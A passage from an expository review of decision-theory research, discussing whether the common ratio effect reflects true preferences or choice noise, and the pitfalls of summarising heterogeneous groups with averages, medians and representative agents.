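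In 85 versions (59%), significantly more people chose AD than BC, which is the usual effect. In 15 (10%), significantly more chose BC than AD, and in 43 (30%) the difference was not significant.

The difference between the frequencies of AD and BC equals the difference between the frequencies of A and C, so this also tests whether people chose A and C equally often. Echenique and Tserenjigmid call it the weak paired choice test. Random expected utility predicts equal frequencies, but a Fechner model does not. The 85 versions are therefore evidence against expected utility only if one accepts random expected utility as the model of noise.

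### When the effect appears

The effect depends heavily on the ratio r by which researchers scale down the winning probabilities. In an experiment by Leland and colleagues that the review includes, 137 people chose between $30 for sure (A) and an 80% chance of $40 (B), and between scaled-down versions of the two:

| Ratio r | Scaled-down choice (C or D) | Chose A | Chose C | Chose AD | Chose BC |
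|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75% chance of $30 or 60% chance of $40 | 93% | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50% chance of $30 or 40% chance of $40 | 93% | 68% | 26% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 25% chance of $30 or 20% chance of $40 | 93% | 55% | 39% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 5% chance of $30 or 4% chance of $40 | 93% | 31% | 64% | 1% |

Across the 143 versions, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated that lowering r by 0.1 raises the share of AD choices by about 5 percentage points. The share was about 21 points higher when researchers described the lotteries with simple probabilities instead of frequencies or several stages. It was also higher when the two prizes were close together and when the prizes were large but hypothetical.

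Moving the sure amount can reverse the effect. In a 2010 experiment by Blavatskyy, 93 people chose between various sure amounts and a 75% chance of $40, and again after a cut of both probabilities to a third:

| Sure amount | Chose A | Chose C | Chose AD | Chose BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | 91% | 83% | 15% | 6% |
| $30 | 72% | 87% | 10% | 25% |
| $25 | 42% | 56% | 20% | 34% |
| $20 | 26% | 52% | 13% | 39% |
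| $15 | 9% | 37% | 5% | 33% |

Some of this looks like Fechner noise, since the group's choice frequencies moved towards 50% in the scaled-down pair when the sure amount was $35 or $15. But such noise doesn't explain the result for $30, where people already favoured the safe option and favoured it more in the scaled-down pair.

### How large a gap noise can explain

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, distinguish the common ratio effect, which is a pattern in people's choices, from a common ratio preference, which is a real change in what a person prefers when the probabilities shrink. Earlier writers had often treated the two as one. They argue that we can infer little about the preference from the effect unless we make strong assumptions about noise.

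To see why, suppose that everyone maximises expected utility. A share q of the group prefers A and C, and the rest prefer B and D. People err at most half the time, but their error rates may differ between the two pairs. Let λ_A and λ_C be the probabilities that someone who prefers A and C actually chooses them, and λ_B and λ_D the corresponding probabilities for someone who prefers B and D. The expected frequencies are

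P(A) = qλ_A + (1 − q)(1 − λ_B)

P(C) = qλ_C + (1 − q)(1 − λ_D).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

P(A) − P(C) = q(λ_A − λ_C) + (1 − q)(λ_D − λ_B).

Every λ is between ½ and 1, so neither difference in brackets can exceed ½. The gap between the two frequencies therefore can't exceed 50 percentage points, but it can take any smaller value. In an online appendix, McGranaghan and colleagues describe a group in which 75% choose A and 25% choose C. Half of the people prefer A and C, and they always choose A but choose C only half the time. The other half prefer B and D, and they choose A half the time and never choose C.

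This example is rather contrived, because half the group errs only in the original pair and the other half only in the scaled-down pair. If both kinds of people must err at least as often in the scaled-down pair as in the original pair, as they must in a Fechner model, then the frequency of C must be at least half that of A. A could still be chosen two thirds of the time and C one third.

According to the counts in the review, only about a dozen of the 143 published versions exceed the 50-point limit, some of them narrowly or with fewer than 20 participants. The version with r = 0.05 in the table above clearly exceeds it, with a gap of 62 points.

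### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues propose to replace the choices with paired valuations. Participants state the amount m₁ that would make them indifferent between receiving it for sure and a chance p of winning y. They also state the amount m₂ that would make them indifferent between a chance r of winning it and a chance rp of winning y. Under expected utility,

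u(m₁) = p·u(y) and r·u(m₂) = rp·u(y).

The r cancels, so m₁ and m₂ are equal. By contrast, the person described earlier values money in proportion to its amount but treats an 80% chance as 70%. They would exchange an 80% chance of 4,000 for a sure 2,800, and a 20% chance of 4,000 for a 25% chance of 3,200. For any smaller prize x between 2,800 and 3,200, they would choose A and D, which is a common ratio preference.

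People's stated amounts also contain noise. But if the noise is centred on the true amount, it doesn't matter that answers may be more scattered in one task than in the other. McGranaghan and colleagues use two tests:

- The mean test checks whether m₁ and m₂ are equal on average. It is fair if the noise adds to or subtracts from the true amount and averages zero.
- The sign test checks whether m₂ is larger than m₁ as often as it is smaller. It is fair if the errors in the two amounts are jointly symmetric around the same value, so that any pair of errors is as likely as its mirror image.

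They gave paired valuation tasks to 900 people online and found no systematic common ratio preference. As Shubatt and Yang (2026) describe the results in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, people valued lotteries with a low chance of winning at more than their average payout and lotteries with a high chance at less, to about the same extent in the original and scaled-down tasks. This is also hard to explain with prospect theory. The usual explanation for such valuations is that people distort probabilities, but the same distortion should have made m₁ and m₂ differ.

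Participants differed substantially in ways the average did not show. Some people's valuations indicated a common ratio preference, while other people's indicated the reverse. These valuations helped predict who would show the effect in later choices. McGranaghan and colleagues also used those choices to show how noise can produce the common ratio effect in people without the preference.

Earlier evidence from valuations was limited and mixed. McGranaghan and colleagues found six studies and obtained comparable averages from two. In Dean and Ortoleva's study, scaling down the probabilities raised the equivalent amount from $4.00 to $4.40 and from $8.00 to $8.55. In Castillo and Eil's study, the changes in four comparisons ranged from a fall of $0.18 to a rise of $0.46.

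### Are valuations a fairer test?

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that the valuation tests are biased under the same noise model that led McGranaghan and colleagues to distrust choices. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the money, and consider an 80% chance of $30. Its expected utility is 0.8 × √30 = 4.38, so the person's true equivalent is 4.38², or $19.20. Let noise raise or lower the utility comparison by 1, with equal probability. In the original task, the person then states either 5.38² or 3.38², which average $20.20, $1 more than the true equivalent.

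If r is 0.4, the scaled-down comparison is 0.4·√m₂ = 0.4 × 4.38 ± 1. Dividing by 0.4 turns the error of 1 into an error of 2.5, so the person states either 6.88² or 1.88² dollars, which average $25.45. The mean test would therefore indicate a common ratio preference in someone who maximises expected utility with noise.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, when p is above one half, expected utility can produce any pair of positive average amounts, depending on risk aversion and the spread of the noise. But McGranaghan and colleagues had already shown in their appendix that the mean test is biased towards finding the effect when a cautious person's utilities are equally noisy in both tasks. They didn't find the effect, so this bias can't explain their result. Bias could hide a real effect only if the stated amounts were noisier in the original task.

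The sign test gives the right answer in this example if the errors are independent, because m₂ is then above m₁ half the time. It can fail when the errors are related. Suppose someone's true equivalent is $24 in both tasks and their stated amounts (m₁, m₂) are equally likely to be ($23, $24), ($24, $25) or ($25, $23). Each amount averages $24 and scatters symmetrically around it, yet m₂ is larger two thirds of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that related errors can produce any result on the sign test, and that the test can be biased even with independent errors if people misperceive probabilities.

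These results show only what is possible. Errors could hide a common ratio preference in the data of 900 people only if they were related in a way that happened to offset it, and nobody has shown that they were.

Shubatt and Yang have evidence that noise in valuations is biased. They asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries in several ways. One pair was a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. When people named an equivalent amount to win with a 20% chance, they valued the 2% chance of $30 more on average. When they named an equivalent chance of winning $30, they valued the 20% chance of $3 more. The ranking of the two lotteries differed between the two methods for 66% of participants. If errors were independent and each person's usual ranking were the same under both methods, the expected rate would be at most 50%.

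They explain this by suggesting that people find some prices hard to compare with a lottery, and that when they are unsure, their answers drift towards the middle of the range. Shubatt and Yang nevertheless defend paired valuations. In their model, multiplying all the winning probabilities by r doesn't change how hard the comparison is, so the bias is the same in m₁ and m₂. The difference between m₁ and m₂ therefore still shows whether a preference has changed.

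But if errors in choices also depended only on this kind of difficulty, scaling down the probabilities wouldn't change the error rate. The weak test would then be fair, and there would be less reason to replace choices with valuations.

### The same side of one half

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend using what they call the strong paired choice test instead of valuations. It requires only that people choose A at least half the time if and only if they choose C at least half the time. A single expected-utility maximiser with Fechner errors always passes, because scaling down the lotteries' probabilities can't move that person's choice probability across 50%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the test is also fair under random expected utility, several models with correlated errors, and symmetric errors in how people perceive probabilities.

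The two tests give these results:

| | 143 versions in the review | Choices in the 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio effect, strong test | 41% | 10% |
| Reverse effect, strong test | 7% | 10% |

By comparison, people chose A more often than C in 79% of the 143 versions. Echenique and Tserenjigmid conclude that the effect is still common under the stricter criterion.

The percentages describe experiments and don't show how many people have a common ratio preference. They also depend only on observed frequencies, so a version in which 51% chose A and 49% chose C counts as a violation. If 100 people made both choices by tossing a coin, their frequencies would fall on opposite sides of one half about 50% of the time. The equal rates of 10% in the 2024 experiment therefore aren't evidence of a systematic effect. The imbalance between 41% and 7% in the older experiments is much harder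 to attribute to sampling error.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid compared their test with the 50-point limit in a simulation. They assumed a person who follows prospect theory with moderately distorted probabilities. This person chooses between 12 for sure (A) and an even chance of 30, and then between a 20% chance of 12 (C) and a 10% chance of 30. With their noise, the person should choose A about 60% of the time and C about 31% of the time, a gap of 29 points, even though the underlying preference reverses. In 10,000 simulated experiments with 100 answers to each choice, the 50-point limit rejected expected utility three times, and the strong test rejected it 9,727 times.

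So a researcher who allows for every possible kind of noise will miss large violations. But every simulated answer came from the same preferences, and the strong test can give the wrong result when people's preferences differ.

The earlier mixture of cautious and bold logit choosers would fail it, and less extreme preferences are enough. Suppose B is an 80% chance of y, r is 0.25, u(y) is 1 and the precision is 20. For 60% of people u(x) is 0.9, and for the other 40% it is 0.5. Multiplied by the precision, A's advantage is 2 for the cautious people and −6 for the bold ones, and both figures shrink to a quarter in the scaled-down pair:

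| | Share of group | Chooses A | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(x) = 0.9 | 60% | 88.1% | 62.2% |
| u(x) = 0.5 | 40% | 0.2% | 18.2% |
| Whole group | 100% | 53% | 45% |

The group fails the strong test, although everyone in it maximises expected utility with noise and would pass the test individually. Echenique and Tserenjigmid's proofs for Fechner models assume a single utility function, so they don't cover this group.

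The limit that kept such mixtures from explaining Kahneman and Tversky's percentages applies here too. When r is 0.25, the frequency of C can't fall below about 70% of the frequency of A (the limit is higher if nearly everyone chooses A). A group can therefore fail the strong test in this way only if fewer than about 71% choose A. Some experiments are far outside this range. In one from the review, by DeKay and colleagues, 192 people made hypothetical choices, and 85% chose $60 for sure over an 80% chance of $100, but only 30% chose a 25% chance of $60 over a 20% chance of $100. In a mixture of logit choosers, at least 60% would have chosen C.

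### The choice of problems

The prizes and probabilities also affect how often a real common ratio preference can show up in choices. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated the choices that another imaginary person with distorted probabilities would make without noise in 3,645 problems, with prizes from 1 to 10 and probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. The person showed the common ratio effect in only 383 problems, or 10.5%. In all 383, the sure amount was within 20% of B's average payout. In the other problems, one option was attractive enough that the person chose it both times.

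McGranaghan and colleagues' experiment covered a wider range of problems than earlier research, which could explain why the effect was rarer there. It is less clear why the reverse effect was just as common. In Echenique and Tserenjigmid's exercise, the person's choices in all the other problems were consistent with expected utility.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) mapped the range more fully in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. They recruited 2,102 people online and used 20 combinations of p and r, four for each person. They also linked the common ratio problem to the common consequence problem by adding a third option. Here is one of their examples, with p = 0.9 and r = 0.1:

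| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $27 for sure | 90% chance of $35 |
| Mixed | $27 for sure | 9% chance of $35 and 90% chance of $27 |
| Scaled-down | 10% chance of $27 | 9% chance of $35 |

The original and scaled-down choices form a common ratio problem. The mixed and scaled-down choices form a common consequence problem, because they differ only in whether a 90% chance of $27 is added to both options. In the mixed choice, the riskier option gives $27 with probability 0.9 and the original gamble with probability 0.1. Comparing the mixed choice with the original choice shows whether people like such mixtures. Under expected utility, the mixing should not affect which option they prefer.

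Participants stated how large the bigger prize would have to be to make them indifferent in each choice. Call these amounts h₁ for the original, h₂ for the mixed and h₃ for the scaled-down choice. A common ratio preference means that h₁ is larger than h₃, because the person demands more to give up a sure thing. The three comparisons are linked by

h₁ − h₃ = (h₁ − h₂) + (h₂ − h₃).

The common ratio preference is the sum of the liking for mixtures and the common consequence preference. Someone whose amounts were $70, $58 and $66 would have a common ratio preference of $4, which is a $12 liking for mixtures minus an $8 reverse common consequence preference.

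On average, people liked mixtures, and liked them more when p or r was small. The common ratio preference grew as r fell and was absent at the two largest values of r. The common consequence preference was small when p was large and strongly reversed when p was small. Both classic effects appeared near the probabilities used by Allais and by Kahneman and Tversky. Over much of the remaining range, people showed a modest common ratio preference and a reverse common consequence preference. Neither expected utility nor the leading alternatives predict that combination.

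Using the same method as in their 2024 experiment, the same researchers find an average common ratio preference when r is small enough. The 2024 result is therefore not a reason to dismiss the preference in general.

The averages again described few people well. Each person could show a preference, its reverse or neither on each of the three comparisons, which makes 27 possible patterns. The most common pattern, the combination just described, accounted for only 15% of observations. Because participants gave some valuations more than once, McGranaghan and colleagues could separate lasting differences in preference from noise. They estimated that these differences accounted for about half of the variation in valuations.

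### Evidence from fast answers

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, accept that earlier choice data could reflect noise. To address this, they repeat each choice many times and measure response times, as in the work on transitivity.

Let v be a person's preference for the safer option at a particular moment, which is the true utility difference plus noise. The person chooses the safer option when v is positive and the riskier one when it is negative, and answers faster the further v is from zero. The safe choices made within t seconds are then those with v above some cutoff k, and the risky choices made within t seconds are those with v below −k. The response-time condition is that, however short or long t is, the person has made at least as many safe choices as risky ones by then:

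P(v > k) ≥ P(v < −k) for every k ≥ 0.

The average of v can be written as

average of v = ∫₀^∞ [P(v > k) − P(v < −k)] dk.

If the condition holds, the average of v can't be negative. Because the noise averages zero, this average is the true utility difference, so the person does not prefer the riskier option, and prefers the safer one if the inequality is strict somewhere. Noise could make someone choose their less preferred option most of the time, but only if frequent weak noise favoring that option were balanced by rare strong noise favoring the other. The strong noise would produce very fast choices of the option the person prefers.

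The argument covers both Fechner models and random expected utility, because in both the average of v in the scaled-down pair is r times its average in the original pair. It requires no assumption about the shape of the noise or the utility function. But if the condition fails, researchers learn nothing about the preference.

The 115 participants were students in Zurich. Each made 198 choices, with 11 repetitions of each pair, separated by other choices. Everyone gave inconsistent answers at least once. The response-time condition nevertheless revealed a preference in 89% of cases on average, with 93% for pairs that included a sure amount and 86% for the scaled-down pairs. The percentages and test statistics that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report imply these numbers of reversals, in Swiss francs:

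| Original choice | People with both preferences revealed | Safe, then risky (usual effect) | Risky, then safe (reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Common ratio* | | | |
| 16 for sure or 80% chance of 21 | 94 | 55 (59%) | 6 (6%) |
| 19 for sure or 72% chance of 27 | 95 | 59 (62%) | 8 (8%) |
| 11 for sure or 85% chance of 14 | 97 | 45 (46%) | 9 (9%) |
| *Common consequence* | | | |
| 17 for sure or 15% chance of 23 and 80% chance of 17 | 84 | 19 (23%) | 6 (7%) |
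| 26 for sure or 12% chance of 31 and 86% chance of 26 | 90 | 12 (13%) | 14 (16%) |
| 12 for sure or 10% chance of 18 and 85% chance of 12 | 93 | 27 (29%) | 10 (11%) |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that noise can't explain the effects. As in the work on transitivity, sampling error weakens this conclusion, because they had only 11 answers per pair. Suppose someone tosses a coin for every answer. If we count their answers from fastest to slowest, the chance that the risky option never falls behind is 462/2,048, or about 23%. Such a person would then seem to prefer the risky option. (The researchers smoothed the response times, so this is only approximate.)

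Someone who prefers the safer option and errs less than half the time is even less likely to give this false signal. So even if all 115 people had been nearly indifferent in the scaled-down pair, we would expect no more than about 26 false reversals. The common ratio problems produced 55, 59 and 45 reversals, so sampling error could account for some of them, but not most. It could account for much more of the common consequence results.

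People may also pick a sure amount quickly because it is easy to read rather than because they strongly prefer it, which would make a preference for A too easy to reveal. This can't be the whole explanation, because the condition also requires people to choose A at least as often as B over all 11 repetitions.

The experiment doesn't show how general the preference is, because all three common ratio problems used conditions in which the effect is easiest to find. The sure amount was slightly below the gamble's average payout, and r was 0.25 or 0.2. Even in these problems, 29% to 44% of the people with two revealed preferences were consistent with expected utility.

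Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think their results are compatible with the 2024 valuation experiment, since failing to find a preference with one method doesn't prove that the preference is absent. They also doubt the sign test's requirement that noise be symmetric. Symmetric noise would make the response-time condition hold for every pair, but the condition failed in about 11% of cases in their data and in 23% to 43% in three other datasets. With so few repetitions, some of those failures must be due to chance.

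### What the assumptions buy

The dispute is largely about which explanations to rule out in advance. Suppose 80% of a group choose A, as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, and r is 0.25. The lowest expected frequency of C that is still compatible with expected utility depends on what we assume:

| Assumption about the group | Lowest frequency of C |
|---|---|
| Tastes vary, but nobody makes errors | 80% |
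| Tastes differ, and everyone follows the logit rule | 56% |
| Everyone has the same preference and errs less than half the time | 50% |
| Preferences differ, and nobody errs less often in the scaled-down pair | 40% |
| Preferences differ, and error rates can be anything up to one half | 30% |

Kahneman and Tversky's figure of 35% contradicts expected utility under all of these assumptions except the last, although the shortfall from 40% is small enough to be due to chance. Echenique and Tserenjigmid get a sensitive test by assuming either that people make no errors or that everyone in the group has the same preference. McGranaghan and colleagues make neither assumption when they analyse choices, so almost no result can count against expected utility.

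Valuations restore the ability to detect small violations and measure them in money, as long as errors in the two amounts are centred in the same way. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't need to assume this, or that people share a preference, because they test each person separately. But they have to collect many answers to each problem and assume that faster answers reflect stronger preferences.

When r is small and the sure amount is close to the gamble's average payout, the response times and the largest gaps in choice frequencies make it very unlikely that noise explains the whole effect. The evidence for a general common ratio preference is much weaker, because the average preference disappears in valuations when r is large, and some people have the opposite preference even in problems that favour the usual effect.

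## Which single value, if any, represents a group?

Researchers usually summarise their participants with a single number, such as an average preference or a median coefficient, even when they know the participants differ. Three such numbers are easy to confuse: the average of everyone's choices, the choice of a person with average tastes, and the parameter that best fits the pooled choices. They can differ widely even when everyone follows the same simple model.

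### The average choice and the average person

Suppose person i chooses option A over option B with probability Φ(t_i), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is at most t. In this Fechner model, t_i is A's utility advantage over B for that person, divided by the standard deviation of their noise. Someone with a t_i of 1 chooses A 84% of the time.

Suppose also that t_i varies across people, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If we draw a person at random, they choose A whenever Z is no greater than their t_i, or in other words whenever Z − t_i is no greater than 0. This difference is also normal, with mean −μ and variance 1 + σ², because the noise and the differences between people are independent. Therefore

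expected frequency of A = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)).

If μ is 1 and σ is 1.5, the square root is 1.80 and the group chooses A Φ(0.55), or 71%, of the time. A person with the average t_i chooses it 84% of the time. The group's figure is lower because choice probabilities can't exceed 1. A person one standard deviation above the mean chooses A 99% of the time, only 15 points more than the average person, but a person one standard deviation below the mean chooses it 31% of the time, 53 points less.

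A researcher who assumes that everyone is alike will infer from the 71% that t is 0.55, although the average t_i is 1. One person with an advantage of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.80 would also produce 71%. The variance of that apparent noise is 3.25, of which 1 is noise in individuals' choices. The other 2.25, or 69%, comes from differences between people.

The pooled model fits the 71% perfectly, so the mistake doesn't show in its fit. Asking the question again would reveal it, because only 22% of this group would switch answers, compared with 41% if everyone had the same choice probability.

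### Averaged curves

The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that a mean learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. As *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts, he concluded that averaged data generally can't show what form an individual's learning takes.

Suppose ten people guess between two answers until they discover a rule, and are always right from then on. If a different person discovers the rule before each of ten blocks of trials, the group's average accuracy rises steadily from 55% to 100%, although nobody learns gradually. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, describes how averages similarly hide how quickly many animals go from novice to expert.

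Averaging can also change the mathematical form of a curve. Suppose half of a group each day forget 50% of what they still remember, and the other half forget 10%. Each person's memory declines exponentially, by a constant proportion each day. On average, the group remembers 70% after one day, 53% after two and 43% after three, so it loses 30% of what it still remembers on the first day, 24% on the second and 19% on the third. A decline whose proportional loss shrinks over time looks more like a power function, and *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) shows mathematically that averages of exponential curves tend towards power functions.

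This happens with real data too. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, Heathcote and colleagues analysed the learning curves of 475 people and found that an exponential function fitted better than a power function in more than 80% of cases, although averaging favoured the power function. For similarity judgements, *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* reports that two standard models often fit averaged data very well even if they fail for every individual.

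Utility functions change form in the same way. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, consider people who each have constant relative risk aversion and who share a prize. Suppose there are two of them, with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, and their representative's utility is the average of theirs. The representative's coefficient at a prize of x is then

(0.2·x^(−0.2) + 0.8·x^(−0.8)) / (x^(−0.2) + x^(−0.8)).

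This is 0.5 when the prize is $1 and 0.24 when it is $100. The representative becomes more willing to take risks as the stakes rise, although neither person does.

Jackson and Yariv prove that, when people can receive different amounts, a group can have a representative with the same type of utility function as its members only if that type is linear in the amount. The functions used in prospect theory are not linear, so they don't meet this requirement. The requirement is strict, since a representative with a different type of utility function might still reproduce the group's choices. But, as with the logit rule, a formula that describes each member does not necessarily describe the group.

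### Mean, median and mode

Even if researchers could measure everyone's parameter without error, they would still have to decide how to summarise the results. Loss aversion, for example, is measured by a coefficient that shows how heavily a person weighs a loss compared with an equal gain. A value of 1 means the person weighs the two equally, and a value of 2 means they weigh the loss twice as heavily.

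Suppose two people have loss-aversion coefficients of 0.5 and 2, and otherwise value money in proportion to its amount. To accept a coin flip that could lose them $1, the first needs a possible win of at least $0.50 and the second at least $2. The average is $1.25, so the pair seem averse to losses. But if we ask how much they would risk on a coin flip to win $1, the first would risk up to $2 and the second up to $0.50. The average is again $1.25, but now the pair seem to care more about gains than losses.

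The geometric mean of the coefficients is √(0.5 × 2) = 1. It treats doubling and halving as equal and opposite, so it gives the same answer whichever way up the ratio is written. It is right for finding out whether people lean, in proportional terms, towards losses or gains. The arithmetic mean is right for budgeting. If an experimenter offers each person the smallest prize that persuades them to risk $1, the prizes will average $1.25.

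Loss-aversion coefficients can't be negative but have no upper limit, so a few very high values often pull the mean up. Suppose the coefficients in a large group follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms are normally distributed. If the median is 1.7 and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.7, the usual summaries are:

| Summary | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
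| Mode | 1.04 | Around which value are people most concentrated? |
| Median, and here also the geometric mean | 1.70 | How large must a prize be, per dollar at risk, for half the group to accept an even bet? |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.17 | What is the average prize per dollar at risk if each person gets the smallest one they would accept? |

Judging by the mode, people are hardly averse to losses, although 78% of this group have a coefficient above 1. The mode also depends on the scale, and would correspond to a coefficient of 1.7 if we plotted the logarithms. The median doesn't have this problem, and extreme values barely affect it, so it is a sensible summary of one parameter. But the medians of several parameters don't necessarily describe a person.

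### The medians of prospect theory

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper on cumulative prospect theory. They estimated five parameters for each participant and reported the medians, which give these formulas:

value of winning x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25·x^0.88

weight of a probability p = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these numbers, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, and an 80% chance counts as about 61%.

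Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, point out that the loss-aversion estimate of 2.25 came from 25 graduate students and that Tversky and Kahneman reported neither a mean nor any measure of spread. Financial economists still use the estimate in simulations.

A person with all five median parameters would not give the median answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants how large a prize would make them indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with an even chance of winning the prize or losing a given amount. The median answers were $61 for a loss of $25 and $202 for a loss of $100, whereas the formulas above, with the median parameters, give about $69 and $274.

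Regenwetter and colleagues went further and asked how different people could be if the published medians were exactly right. They constructed seven imaginary people who all follow the theory. The medians of their five parameters match the published ones, and so do their median answers to six of Tversky and Kahneman's eight questions about loss aversion. Here are their loss-aversion coefficients and their answers to one of the questions:

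| Imaginary person | Loss-aversion coefficient | Prize that would offset an even chance of losing $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | $61 |
| 2 | 9.67 | $70 |
| 3 | 4.11 | Less than 1 cent |
| 4 | 0.681 | $234 |
| 5 | 0.001 | Less than 1 cent |
| 6 | 9.95 | $105 |
| 7 | 2.25 | $0.21 |
| Median | 2.25 | $61 |

Person 7 has the median coefficient but would risk $25 to win 21 cents, because they give almost no weight to a 50% chance of losing. Judging by Person 1's coefficient, losses would hardly matter to them, yet they give the median answer because they give little weight to a 50% chance of winning and their utility levels off faster for gains than for losses. A loss-aversion coefficient therefore means little without the person's other parameters.

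Each of the seven lacks at least one feature that writers usually attribute to prospect theory, such as loss aversion or overweighting of small probabilities. Regenwetter and colleagues also note that almost half of a population could have loss-aversion coefficients below 2 even if the median is 2.25.

This proves only what is possible. Some of the seven are very odd. Person 1 gives more weight to a 1% chance of winning than to a 50% chance, and for five of the seven, raising the probability of a gain or a loss can lower its weight. Real people probably don't differ this much, but we can't tell from Tversky and Kahneman's medians how much they do differ. Regenwetter and colleagues are right that the paper should at least have given the range of the middle half.

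They left out the other two questions because the published medians contradict the theory. In one of them, participants named an amount x that would make an even chance of $20 or x as good as an even chance of $50 or $120. The median answer was $149, but with the theory's parameters in their usual ranges, nobody who follows it can answer less than $150. At least half of the participants must therefore have departed from the theory. But the gap is only a dollar, so slight errors or rounding could explain it.

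### Hundreds of estimates of loss aversion

Since 1992, many researchers have estimated loss aversion in other groups. Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates from 150 articles, including laboratory experiments, surveys, television game shows and a study of monkeys. In the version published in 2024, they estimate a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean is between 1.820 and 2.102. Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 is above this interval.

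The interval is narrow because there are so many estimates, but the estimates vary widely. In the working paper, the standard deviation between papers is 0.743 after allowing for sampling error. If the papers' underlying values follow the log-normal distribution that Brown and colleagues fitted, about 95% of them lie between 0.9 and 3.8. This is variation between studies and doesn't show how much individuals differ. Study characteristics, such as the type of participant or reward, explained only 14.4% of the variance.

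The way researchers summarised their participants made a clear difference:

| Type of estimate | Number | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| One value fitted to pooled choices | 286 | 1.96 |
| Mean of individual estimates | 159 | 2.95 |
| Median of individual estimates | 162 | 1.83 |

These figures mostly come from different studies, which could explain some of the gaps. But in 85 cases, researchers reported both the mean and the median for the same people. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, so using the mean instead of the median doubled the apparent loss aversion. A few extreme cases account for much of this difference, as the typical mean was 2.08 and the typical median 1.69.

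The overall figure of 1.955 combines all three types of estimate, so it is a reasonable guess at what a new study would report, but it isn't the coefficient of an average person. It also depends on which studies are included. Two earlier reviews found lower values. One found 1.49 for choices between consumer brands (1.73 after adjustments). The other found 1.31 for experiments with gambles, after re-estimating every coefficient with the same model.

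Brown and colleagues argue that a single number is worth seeking because economists need one for their models and for deciding how many participants to recruit, and will choose it less carefully if they have no careful average to use. This is a good reason to start from 1.955 rather than 2.25, but it doesn't justify applying either figure to everyone, especially as models that estimate the whole distribution are available.

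### When an average is enough

Economists use representative values on a much larger scale when they model all the consumers in a country as one person, the representative agent. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this practice is unjustified and often leads to wrong conclusions, even if every consumer maximises utility. Choices that are consistent for each person may be inconsistent when added together, so a single utility function may not explain the totals.

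The usual defence is that the representative agent is a convenient fiction. An economist who wants to predict total spending doesn't need to describe any particular consumer, just as a shop can order the right amount of bread without knowing who will buy it. The group with a μ of 1 and a σ of 1.5 shows when this works. A pooled model treats the group as one person with an advantage of 1 for option A and noise with a standard deviation of 1.80. Suppose something then raises the average advantage from 1 to 2:

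| Change | Average person chooses A | Pooled model's prediction | Group's actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 84% | 71% | 71% |
| Advantage rises by 1 for everyone | 98% | 87% | 87% |
| Advantage rises by 4 for a random quarter of people | 98% | 87% | 78% |
| Everyone's utility differences double | 98% | 87% | 74% |

The average person's choice probability predicts the total poorly in every row. The pooled model predicts the total correctly if nothing changes or if the change is the same for everyone. It fails if only some people benefit, because many of those people would have chosen A anyway and the rest of the group is unaffected. It also fails when all utility differences double, because a quarter of the group prefer B and now prefer it more strongly.

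Spending follows a similar rule. Suppose one person spends 50 cents of every dollar on food and another spends 10 cents. If each has $100, they spend $60 on food in total. If $50 moves from the second person to the first, they spend $75 + $5 = $80, although total income is unchanged. If both spent 30 cents of every dollar, the total would stay at $60. The economist William Gorman showed in 1953 that total demand is unaffected by how income is divided only if everyone spends an extra dollar in the same way. Kirman notes that a representative can also exist if each person's share of income is fixed and their spending on each good is proportional to their income, but he considers such conditions implausible.

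Kirman's warning about policy follows from this. Many policies are meant to affect some people more than others, so a representative who matched the group's totals before a policy may not match them after it. For example, a rule that limits how much investors can borrow to buy shares affects only those who would have borrowed more than the limit.

An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, tested the defence on a simulated economy whose households differed, could not insure themselves fully and could not adjust their working hours smoothly. They could explain the economy's total employment and consumption with one household only by giving it a utility function that was unstable or had the wrong shape. Economists often run into the same difficulty with actual American data.

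A poor fit can also make economists reject a theory that is true of individuals. American consumption reacts less to changes in income than it would if one person made all the decisions and planned according to their expected long-term income. Kirman describes a model by Richard Clarida in which people of different ages all plan this way and save for retirement, and total consumption is as smooth as in the data.

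The defence does better in some special cases. *Welfare Measurement and Representative Consumer Theory* (Smith and von Haefen, 1997) builds on earlier results that connect individuals who choose by random utility with a representative consumer who has the same total demand. Differences between people can also make totals easier to predict. Demand for a product would collapse if everyone stopped buying it at the same price, but it falls gradually if people stop at different prices. Kirman cites several results of this kind, including one in which total demand behaves well even though individuals only have to stay within their budgets and needn't maximise anything.

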